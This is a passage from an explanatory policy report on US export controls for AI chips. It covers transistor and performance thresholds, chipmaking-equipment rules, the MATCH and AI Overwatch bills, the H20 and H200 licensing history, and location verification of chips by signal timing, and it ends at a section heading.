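The H100 AI chip, the gaming chip and the laptop chip each have more than 30 billion transistors, and they would also exceed the 40 billion allowed from 2029. Raising the threshold to 50 billion would exempt the gaming chip but not the laptop chip. A threshold high enough to exempt the laptop chip would also exempt the H100, which has fewer transistors. No threshold would restrict the H100 while exempting the other two, because a transistor in a display controller or a video decoder counts as much as one in a tensor core.

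The transistor count is more useful for ruling chips out. BIS considers a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, so the test clears small chips easily. For larger chips, the rule relies on the designer's identity. NVIDIA and Apple are approved designers, so a datasheet is enough to clear the RTX 5080 and the M3 Max. If an unknown company ordered a chip identical to the M3 Max, its datasheet would not count, and the chip would still be presumed to be an advanced AI chip.

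Packaging matters because it can combine dies that would pass separately, such as two with 28 billion transistors each, into a package with 56 billion. HBM is also added to the processor at this stage. Whoever does the packaging knows what the finished product contains, which is why BIS accepts attestations only from the foundry or from a packager it has vetted. However, the count covers only a single package, so a buyer could still link many small packages on a circuit board, though with some loss of speed.

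### The revision of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies even more on the designer's identity, and also restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS withdrew both transistor-count rebuttals for designers with a location or ultimate parent in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any of three existing groups of countries under stricter export controls, one of which includes China. A foundry working for such a designer can generally rebut the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorized. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

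Suppose a Chinese company designs a phone chip with 15 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, attest to the count and ship it as an ordinary product. Now the count no longer helps, and a company headquartered in China isn't eligible for either status. TSMC therefore has to treat the phone chip as a data-centre AI chip and apply for a licence. A designer based in Singapore can at least apply for approval.

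BIS also added a licence requirement for any 3A090.a chip, whatever its destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, whose chip designers can't be authorized because the country is outside the eligible groups, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. The revision makes it harder to evade the controls with a false datasheet or a shell company, but it also obstructs a larger number of harmless chips and favours the large, mostly American companies already on the list.

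### Controls on machines and design software

The foundry rules do not constrain a Chinese factory that makes chips for Chinese customers. The United States can limit that factory only by restricting its access to chipmaking equipment.

Lithography machines are the most important. They project light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory later cuts the dies. BIS estimates the finest detail a machine can print with a simple formula:

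minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the width of the cone of light that the lens can focus. The relevant deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an ordinary aperture of about 0.93, the formula gives 52 nanometres. An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and gives 36 nanometres. The US limit of 45 nanometres separates the two types. ASML's first-generation extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) production machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, reach about 10 nanometres.

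A factory can get past the 36-nanometre limit by printing one layer in several exposures, each of which adds some of the lines. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, so BIS also regulates the alignment error between them, called overlay. Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less need a licence to be exported to anywhere in China. For machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, the controls concentrate on particular factories.

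The control lists extend to machines that etch wafers, deposit materials on them, implant ions or inspect the results. They include upgrade kits that raise a covered lithography machine's output by more than 1 percent. They also cover software for designing chips that need multiple exposures, correcting distortions in DUV masks and combining several dies in one package. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that a BIS rule of December 2024 treats a new licence key as a new export of the software, so the controls can reach programs that customers already have.

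The main difficulty is that some leading suppliers, such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, aren't American. The United States claims authority over their products through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how BIS extended this claim in December 2024 to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one US-origin chip. BIS told exporters to presume that every chipmaking machine contains one. But it made exceptions for companies in some allied countries and relied on their governments to adopt similar controls.

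### The Match Act

Allied controls are weaker on maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that US toolmakers can't service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026 to close this gap.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's two main parts. One would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. The other names five Chinese companies, SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and would have the government normally refuse licences for equipment, spare parts and technical support to any of their factories or subsidiaries. US agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and facilities. The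 Commerce Department would then have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to allied companies' products. A later administration could not relax these controls on its own, as it can a BIS rule, because they would be in a statute.

The Dutch government rejects the proposed US MATCH Act as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's chief financial officer has warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce operating income by 16 to 17 percent.

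The servicing provision has since softened. On 4 December 2026 the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. In the new version, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines but wouldn't face an outright ban. The effect on Chinese factories would depend on how often officials grant permission, so the change restores some of the discretion the bill's sponsors wanted to remove.

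### What Chinese factories can make

China has never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under US pressure. Chinese companies bought DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. With repeated exposures, these machines can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips, though at a higher cost and a lower yield (the share of dies that work).

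Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 dies the size of the H100's. At a yield of 80 percent, the wafer produces about 50 working chips, and at 40 percent about 25, for the same machine time. Each extra exposure reduces output because it takes up time on a scarce machine and adds another chance of a defect.

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In the second quarter of 2026 SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it couldn't fully meet demand. Revenue rose 36 percent from a year earlier to $3.01 billion. It reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma Jingjing's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026).

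These results are weak evidence about AI chips because they cover every process SMIC runs, including old ones, and don't show the yield of its most advanced lines. Zhao attributed much of the growth to parts such as power-management chips, which sit beside AI processors. Liang and Li (2026) give a better indication in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. They regard SMIC's limited 7-nanometre-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill.

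Lee reports that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on N+3, found that transistor density is still improving but that the chip is significantly less efficient than its foreign competitors. A data centre with less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same computation. Phone chips such as the Kirin also take up advanced manufacturing capacity that could otherwise make AI chips, and Chinese companies decide how to divide it.

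### How long an equipment control takes

Equipment controls act slowly because existing factories keep running, and buyers who expect a ban lengthen the delay by stockpiling equipment. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Withdrawing maintenance works sooner, but yields would still take 12 to 18 months to fall.

If the Match Act became law at the end of December 2026, the 60 days for listing equipment and the 150 days for negotiation would end in late July 2027. If the United States then refused to permit any servicing, yields would begin to fall between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. The supply of new chips to data centres would fall some months later.

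Epoch AI's estimate that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months implies roughly tenfold growth in two years. An equipment control introduced now would not help a government worried about a model that someone might train in 2027. It could help a great deal if the government expects the competition to last into the 2030s, because the losses accumulate as factories become unable to replace machines or start producing new generations of chips.

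### Do controls speed up substitution?

The main objection to equipment controls is that they give China a reason and the money to build its own supply chain. SMIC's recovery since 2023, when it was discounting and used only 75 percent of its capacity on average, supports this. Tom's Hardware attributes most of the recovery to US export controls, which cut Chinese AI companies off from TSMC and gave SMIC customers with no alternative. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026, companies planned to spend 46 percent of their AI accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30 percent. Ma Jingjing, writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Critics of the Match Act add that Chinese engineers who lose ASML's support could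 take the machines apart and copy them.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China and a sponsor of the bill, replies that China will build its own industry in any case and eventually push ASML out of the market. Some evidence supports him. In 2015, seven years before the first broad US chip controls, China published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set targets for replacing foreign technology. If China was going to replace foreign machines anyway, continued sales would mainly have given its factories better machines in the meantime.

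No one can observe what China would have done without the controls. The available evidence shows that they have greatly increased China's incentive to make its own chips, but have done much less to increase its capability at the hardest step, lithography. Chinese factories have no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume production, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the most advanced scanner from the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was in production use. Company announcements suggest much faster progress. Ma Tong (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reports that Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but a road map doesn't show how many chips SMIC can make.

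The objection grows stronger over time. Each year of restriction leaves China with less computing power but also spurs the research that could end its dependence. If a Chinese company produced a competitive lithography machine without US technology, the United States would lose its leverage over Chinese factories, and other countries could buy the machine too.

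## Writing a performance limit for chips

A limit on finished chips affects the next sale, while controls on chipmaking machines take years to reduce the supply of chips. To write a limit, a regulator has to choose a property of the chip, set a number and define how to measure it. Since 2022 the United States has changed the property several times, usually after NVIDIA had designed a product that met the old limit.

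Writing a performance limit was already a problem before AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure of computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second with one in weighted teraflops. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the change four months earlier.

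### The two formulas

Export classification 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list, relies on two measures of a processor:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP includes the bit length because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. The speed is the highest peak the manufacturer advertises, without sparsity. The die area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a cheap die made on an old process.

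A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Category b has lighter terms, because exporters can use licence exceptions for its data-centre chips that aren't available for data-centre chips in category a.

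### Three chips and the thresholds

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For the GeForce RTX 5080 gaming chip, NVIDIA advertises 1,801 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 900 trillion without it.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
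|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| RTX 5080 | 900 × 4 | 3,600 | 378 | 9.5 | None, as a gaming chip |

The H100's TPP and density are each more than three times their thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. The H20 falls just short of category b because its TPP is 32 below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

The RTX 5080 has a higher TPP than the H20 and more than three times the performance density. These figures would put it in category a, but 3A090 exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't "designed or marketed" for data centres. The exemption protects ordinary customers, but it depends on the seller's plans for the chip, and a buyer can still install gaming cards in a server.

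The exemption does not cover chips with a TPP above 4,800. The larger RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so it falls under 3A090 even though it is a gaming product. NVIDIA's version for China, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of 4,750.

### October 2022: speed and links together

The original limit came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time, the A100, narrowly met both conditions.

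The combination suited the aim of slowing large training runs, which need fast arithmetic and fast links. But a chip that failed either condition was free of the control, so arithmetic speed had no limit as long as the links were slow. NVIDIA announced the A800 about a month later, followed by the H800 in 2023. Published specifications show what changed in each product for China:

| Chip | TPP | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
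|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A100 and A800 figures are for the versions with 80 GB of memory.

Slower links had a modest effect. An H800 needs about 0.7 seconds to send the corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, more than twice as long as an H100, but software can hide much of that delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

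### October 2023: speed and density

A year after the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that rule's limits with the TPP and density thresholds that 3A090 still uses. Link bandwidth was no longer a criterion, and a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

Performance density prevents a different workaround, which is splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960 and a die area of about 204 square millimetres. Each chip is below the TPP threshold of 4,800, and a customer could connect the four on a circuit board. But their density is still 19.4, so all four remain in category a. To get them out of that category, the designer has to make them slower for their size, which means paying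 for more silicon to get the same performance. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 can have any density.

BIS had also received complaints about the complexity of the 2022 rule. One commenter warned that companies without expert staff would either break the rule unknowingly or refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that only experts could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation.

The new limits did not restrict memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which has the same die size as the H100 but only 15 percent of its 16-bit speed. The H20 matches the H100's link bandwidth of 900 GB per second and has faster memory.

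The H20 is close to the fastest data-centre chip that anyone can make from a single die without reaching a threshold. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside category b only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard lithography machines can't print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a one-die chip has to stay below a TPP of 2,400. To get close to 2,400 with a density below 3.2, it needs about 750 square millimetres, and the H20 uses 814.

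A separate rule on memory didn't cover the H20 either. Category 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that transfers more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of its package, but it excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese data centre could therefore buy 96 GB of HBM inside every H20, even though a Chinese chipmaker needed a licence to import loose HBM.

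### What a limit on arithmetic misses

Whether the H20 is slow depends on the workload. In training, the chip reads a weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so TPP is a reasonable guide to speed. In inference for a single user, the chip reads every weight again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

A model with 70 billion parameters shows the difference. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights occupy 70 GB and fit on either an H100 or an H20. Ignoring practical losses, these are the times for one token of one reply:

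| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Tokens per second, if reading sets the pace | 48 | 57 |

The H20 is almost 20 percent faster here, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. For training, the H100 is much faster. A training run that takes ten thousand H100s five days at peak speed would take ten thousand H20s about 33 days.

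The H20's advantage shrinks when an operator processes many requests together. By the same arithmetic, the H20 reaches its calculation limit at about 37 simultaneous replies, whereas the H100 can handle nearly 300. Memory speed matters more again in long conversations, because the chip must also read stored data about each one. A limit on TPP therefore still makes a large chatbot service more expensive but does little to slow individual replies.

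Fast memory matters more as developers use inference to improve their models. A reasoning model generates many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers also train models on text that the models themselves produce. Both require generating a lot of text one token at a time, so fast memory now contributes to training as well.

### April 2025: bandwidth

In April 2025 the US government informed NVIDIA that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited these properties. The notice did not change the published thresholds, so the H20 was still below every limit in 3A090.

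NVIDIA recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. By August the government had changed course and agreed to license H20 sales in return for a share of NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips in China (15 percent, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). The same chip went from unrestricted to blocked to licensed in about four months.

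### January 2026: the H200 rule

The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it too exceeds both the TPP and the density thresholds of category a. According to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January.

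The rule leaves the 3A090 thresholds in place but changes how officials treat licence applications. Previously, they presumed they would refuse a licence for China. They now review applications case by case when the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, is much closer to the limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, is well above both limits. Its B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second.

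BIS no longer limits link bandwidth, but exporters have to report it. The rule stops designers from relabelling memory bandwidth as something else by requiring all traffic between the processor and memory to count as either memory or link bandwidth. But if the memory is on the far side of a link, its traffic can count as link bandwidth, which has no limit.

Two conditions make it hard to exploit these gaps with a new chip. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China and Macau, measured by aggregate TPP, are limited to half of what US customers have bought for use in the United States. If US customers have bought a million units of a chip, China and Macau can receive up to 500,000 in total. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have a quota of zero.

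For example, half a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second. It would pass both performance tests, although it uses newer technology than the H200. The availability condition excludes it unless it was already on sale.

Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. They then face a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

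Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a press release, arguing that export controls should change with technology and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the sales "a big mistake". They disagree about what the sales would replace. If Chinese companies would otherwise buy as many Huawei chips, the sales take business from Huawei and add little to China's computing power. But SMIC's limited capacity makes that unlikely in the short term, so H200s would mostly add to China's computing power.

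### Why H200 sales stopped

On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Sales of these chips were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2 percent of NVIDIA's revenue. Financial Express notes that NVIDIA didn't disclose how much of this came from the H200, one of the Hopper chips.

Kress gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The halt followed the resignation of the previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, over relationships that included one with a suspected Chinese spy. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China's government had for months restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong,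 while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Those 600,000 chips equal about 4 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's worldwide count for January 2026. No US threshold was blocking their sale. The US rule still allows applications, so NVIDIA could resume sales if both governments agreed.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Current US law lets the Commerce Department loosen or tighten chip export controls without asking Congress, as a Reuters report in The Standard explains. The AI Overwatch Act would reduce that freedom. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) set out a House version in June, and the Senate version, *AI OVERWATCH Act* by Banks, Warren and colleagues, uses the same chip limits.

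The bill creates two groups of data-centre chips. A "covered" chip needs a licence for China and several other countries, and officials must notify Congress at least 30 days before they approve one. This group includes everything in 3A090, along with any chip that reaches one of these bandwidth figures:

- 1,400 GB per second to memory
- 1,100 GB per second to other chips
- 1,700 GB per second for the two combined

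The H20 exceeds the memory figure almost three times over, so the bill would put the approach of April 2025 into published law.

Officials would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, meaning one with either a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The B200 would be restricted because of its TPP. A half-size B200 would be restricted because of its density, which would be about 22 if the two dies of a full B200 cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would remain a covered chip.

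Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 also face a stricter test, which restricts them if they reach a TPP of 4,800, or the lower TPP and density figures at which category b begins. This would stop NVIDIA from designing a new chip to fit just under 21,000. But the stricter test has no bandwidth figure, so a successor to the H20 with the same TPP and density but much faster memory would need a licence, though the bill wouldn't require officials to refuse it.

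Existing licences would end when the bill became law. Officials would then have to deny all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. In both versions, the department could begin to change the technical limits only 24 months after that.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, together with the Match Act. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, so the final text may differ from the June version. The block would change little in the short term, because the Trump administration already refuses these sales. Mathur (2026) writes in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that NVIDIA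 had asked to sell Blackwell chips in China without success. The block would mainly stop this or a later administration from quickly reversing that refusal.

### Fixed numbers or discretion

A fixed limit lets companies plan. An engineer can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from a datasheet years before it goes on sale, and a small exporter can do the same without a lawyer. A laboratory can test the result. The same limit applies to every company, so a chief executive gains less from access to the president than under case-by-case decisions.

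The weakness of a published limit is that chipmakers can design to it. NVIDIA needed only about a month to announce the A800, because disabling part of a finished chip is much quicker than designing a new one. BIS took a year to respond, and then another 18 months to restrict the H20. However, a chip designed to meet the limit can still serve the regulator's purpose. The H20 was much worse for training than the H100, as BIS intended. The 2023 rule failed mainly on inference, which it did not limit.

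Fixed limits also become outdated. In 2022 a TPP of 4,800 separated the A100 from nearly all other chips, but a gaming card now exceeds it by 40 percent. Rubin's 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 140,000, so under a fixed limit of 21,000, which allows the H200, buyers fall further behind with each new generation. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the government wants to hold China to a fixed level of chip performance or keep it a fixed distance behind the best chips.

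Officials with discretion can consider properties that a formula omits. A House amendment by Moylan (2026) on assessing Chinese AI chips lists memory capacity, bandwidth, power efficiency, manufacturing cost and several others alongside processing power. Officials can also consider the buyer and act before a new product ships. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended quick action by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

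The same freedom makes policy hard to predict, as NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge shows. Chinese customers can't plan around the policy either, which gives them another reason to buy domestic chips. That freedom also invites lobbying and bargaining, and the H20 and H200 decisions both ended with the government taking a share of the money. NVIDIA and AMD object to the AI Overwatch Act for a different reason. They argue that overly broad restrictions, whoever sets them, would encourage China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

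The history of redesigned chips supports combining numerical limits with official discretion. Arithmetic, memory and links need separate limits, because NVIDIA designed the A800 and the H20 around rules that left at least one of them unrestricted. Officials can then use discretion for chips just below the limits, where redesigned products are likely to appear. The AI Overwatch Act partly does this by covering any chip that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one in 3A090. That phrase is hard to design around, but a company can't calculate whether its chip complies. The delay of at least 24 months before officials can change the numbers is harder to justify, since NVIDIA has redesigned its chips for China in far less time.

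## Checking where chips are

A performance limit determines which chips need a licence, but it doesn't control what happens to them after delivery. A legally sold chip can still be diverted, meaning moved to a user or country that is not allowed to have it. For example, a buyer in Singapore can resell a server to a company in China that US rules bar from having it. The main proposal for detecting diversion is location verification, or checking where a chip is after its sale.

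### Inspections, sworn statements and inventories

The oldest method is to send an inspector to the data centre to read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the sales records. This works even if the chips are switched off, but it takes staff, travel and usually the consent of a foreign government. The result is also valid only for that day, since the owner can move the chips after the inspector leaves.

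A sworn statement from the company costs almost nothing. If the company lied, prosecutors can charge it with making a false statement, but the statement does little to help them detect the lie.

An inventory lists each chip's serial number, owner and site, and the owner updates it after a sale or a move. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a central registry of this kind to support other checks. On its own, an inventory is only as accurate as what owners report. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company counted every GPU at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, but an outsider has no easy way to confirm that count. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking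 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### How signal timing works

Signal timing depends less on the owner's honesty because it uses a physical limit, the speed of light. It is closer to timing an echo than to Apple's Find My service for lost phones, the comparison El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) makes. Brass and Aarne prefer signal timing to satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to falsify.

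The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Because the number is new, the reply can't be a recording.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and converts it into a maximum distance.

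The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or its state. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip may be much closer, because the signal also spends time in routers, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs a moment to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. For a chip at the end of 100 km of cable, the effect looks like this:

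| Extra delay | Measured round trip | Chip must be within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ms | 100 km |
| 4 ms | 5 ms | 500 km |
| 9 ms | 10 ms | 1,000 km |

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest operator can lengthen the round trip but can't make it shorter than the signal's travel time. Delay makes the location estimate less precise, but it can't make a distant chip look close. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within 19 ms rules it out.

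The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 ms to confirm that the chip is still in Vietnam. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 report that Bruna Avellar co-wrote, therefore proposes putting landmarks in or near the major data-centre hubs.

Using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart, and a chip responds to the first in 10 ms and the second in 8 ms. The chip must be within 1,000 km of the first and 800 km of the second. Circles with those radii overlap in a strip about 300 km wide and just under 1,000 km long, with a tenth of the area of the smaller circle. A third landmark off to one side would reduce the area further.

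Some methods estimate a chip's most likely location as well as its maximum distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that uses past measurements to work out where a chip probably is given the delay from each landmark, then picks the location that best fits all the delays. This estimate is more precise, but a physical limit no longer guarantees it, because an owner can shift it by delaying some replies more than others.

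*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested whether timing could locate rented GPUs. Using 167 landmarks from a public measurement network, it placed a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a B200 to within 44 km, in a region with more landmarks. Either result is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but 270 km is too imprecise to confirm that a chip in Hanoi is outside China.

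### Proxies and stolen keys

An owner could try to cheat by putting a proxy, a computer that answers on the chip's behalf, close to the landmark. If the proxy only forwards the challenge to a chip in China, the round trip still includes the journey to China, so the trick fails. The trick works if the proxy can answer by itself. That can happen when the check is a plain ping, which doesn't prove which machine replied, or when someone has extracted the chip's key and copied it to the proxy.

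Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract a key. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* similarly uses the pattern of delays across a die's streaming multiprocessors, which a proxy doesn't reproduce. Neither experiment shows how well fingerprints would work across millions of chips.

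*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) favours better physical protection for the key itself. Even imperfect protection helps if every chip has a different key, because a smuggler then has to extract each key separately.

### What timing can't show

A timing check finds only chips that are switched on and connected. The 600,000 or so H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 could not have responded to one if they were still in their boxes. Some lawful data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports tracking legislation, suggests periodic on-site audits for these data centres.

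A missing reply can therefore mean that a chip has been smuggled or only that it is offline. Suppose a landmark network covers 100,000 chips, and on an ordinary day 0.5 percent of them, or 500, don't reply because of repairs, upgrades or network faults. Another 50 chips on a ship to China would be hard to notice. Waiting helps, because most faults end within days, while a smuggled chip would still not reply. The authority could require each chip to reply at least once every 30 days, for example, and send an inspector if it doesn't. The authority would also need an inventory, because it can notice a missing reply only if it knows that the chip exists.

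Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation that checks whether chips sold together are still near one another. This makes it harder to remove a few chips from a large site, because a smuggler would have to move the whole group, but it doesn't show where the group is.

Timing also doesn't identify the user. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The landmark would measure the same response time in both cases. Avellar and co-authors treat the end location as one of three categories of verification because a government that restricts users as well as places needs other evidence about the users.

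### Cost and reliability

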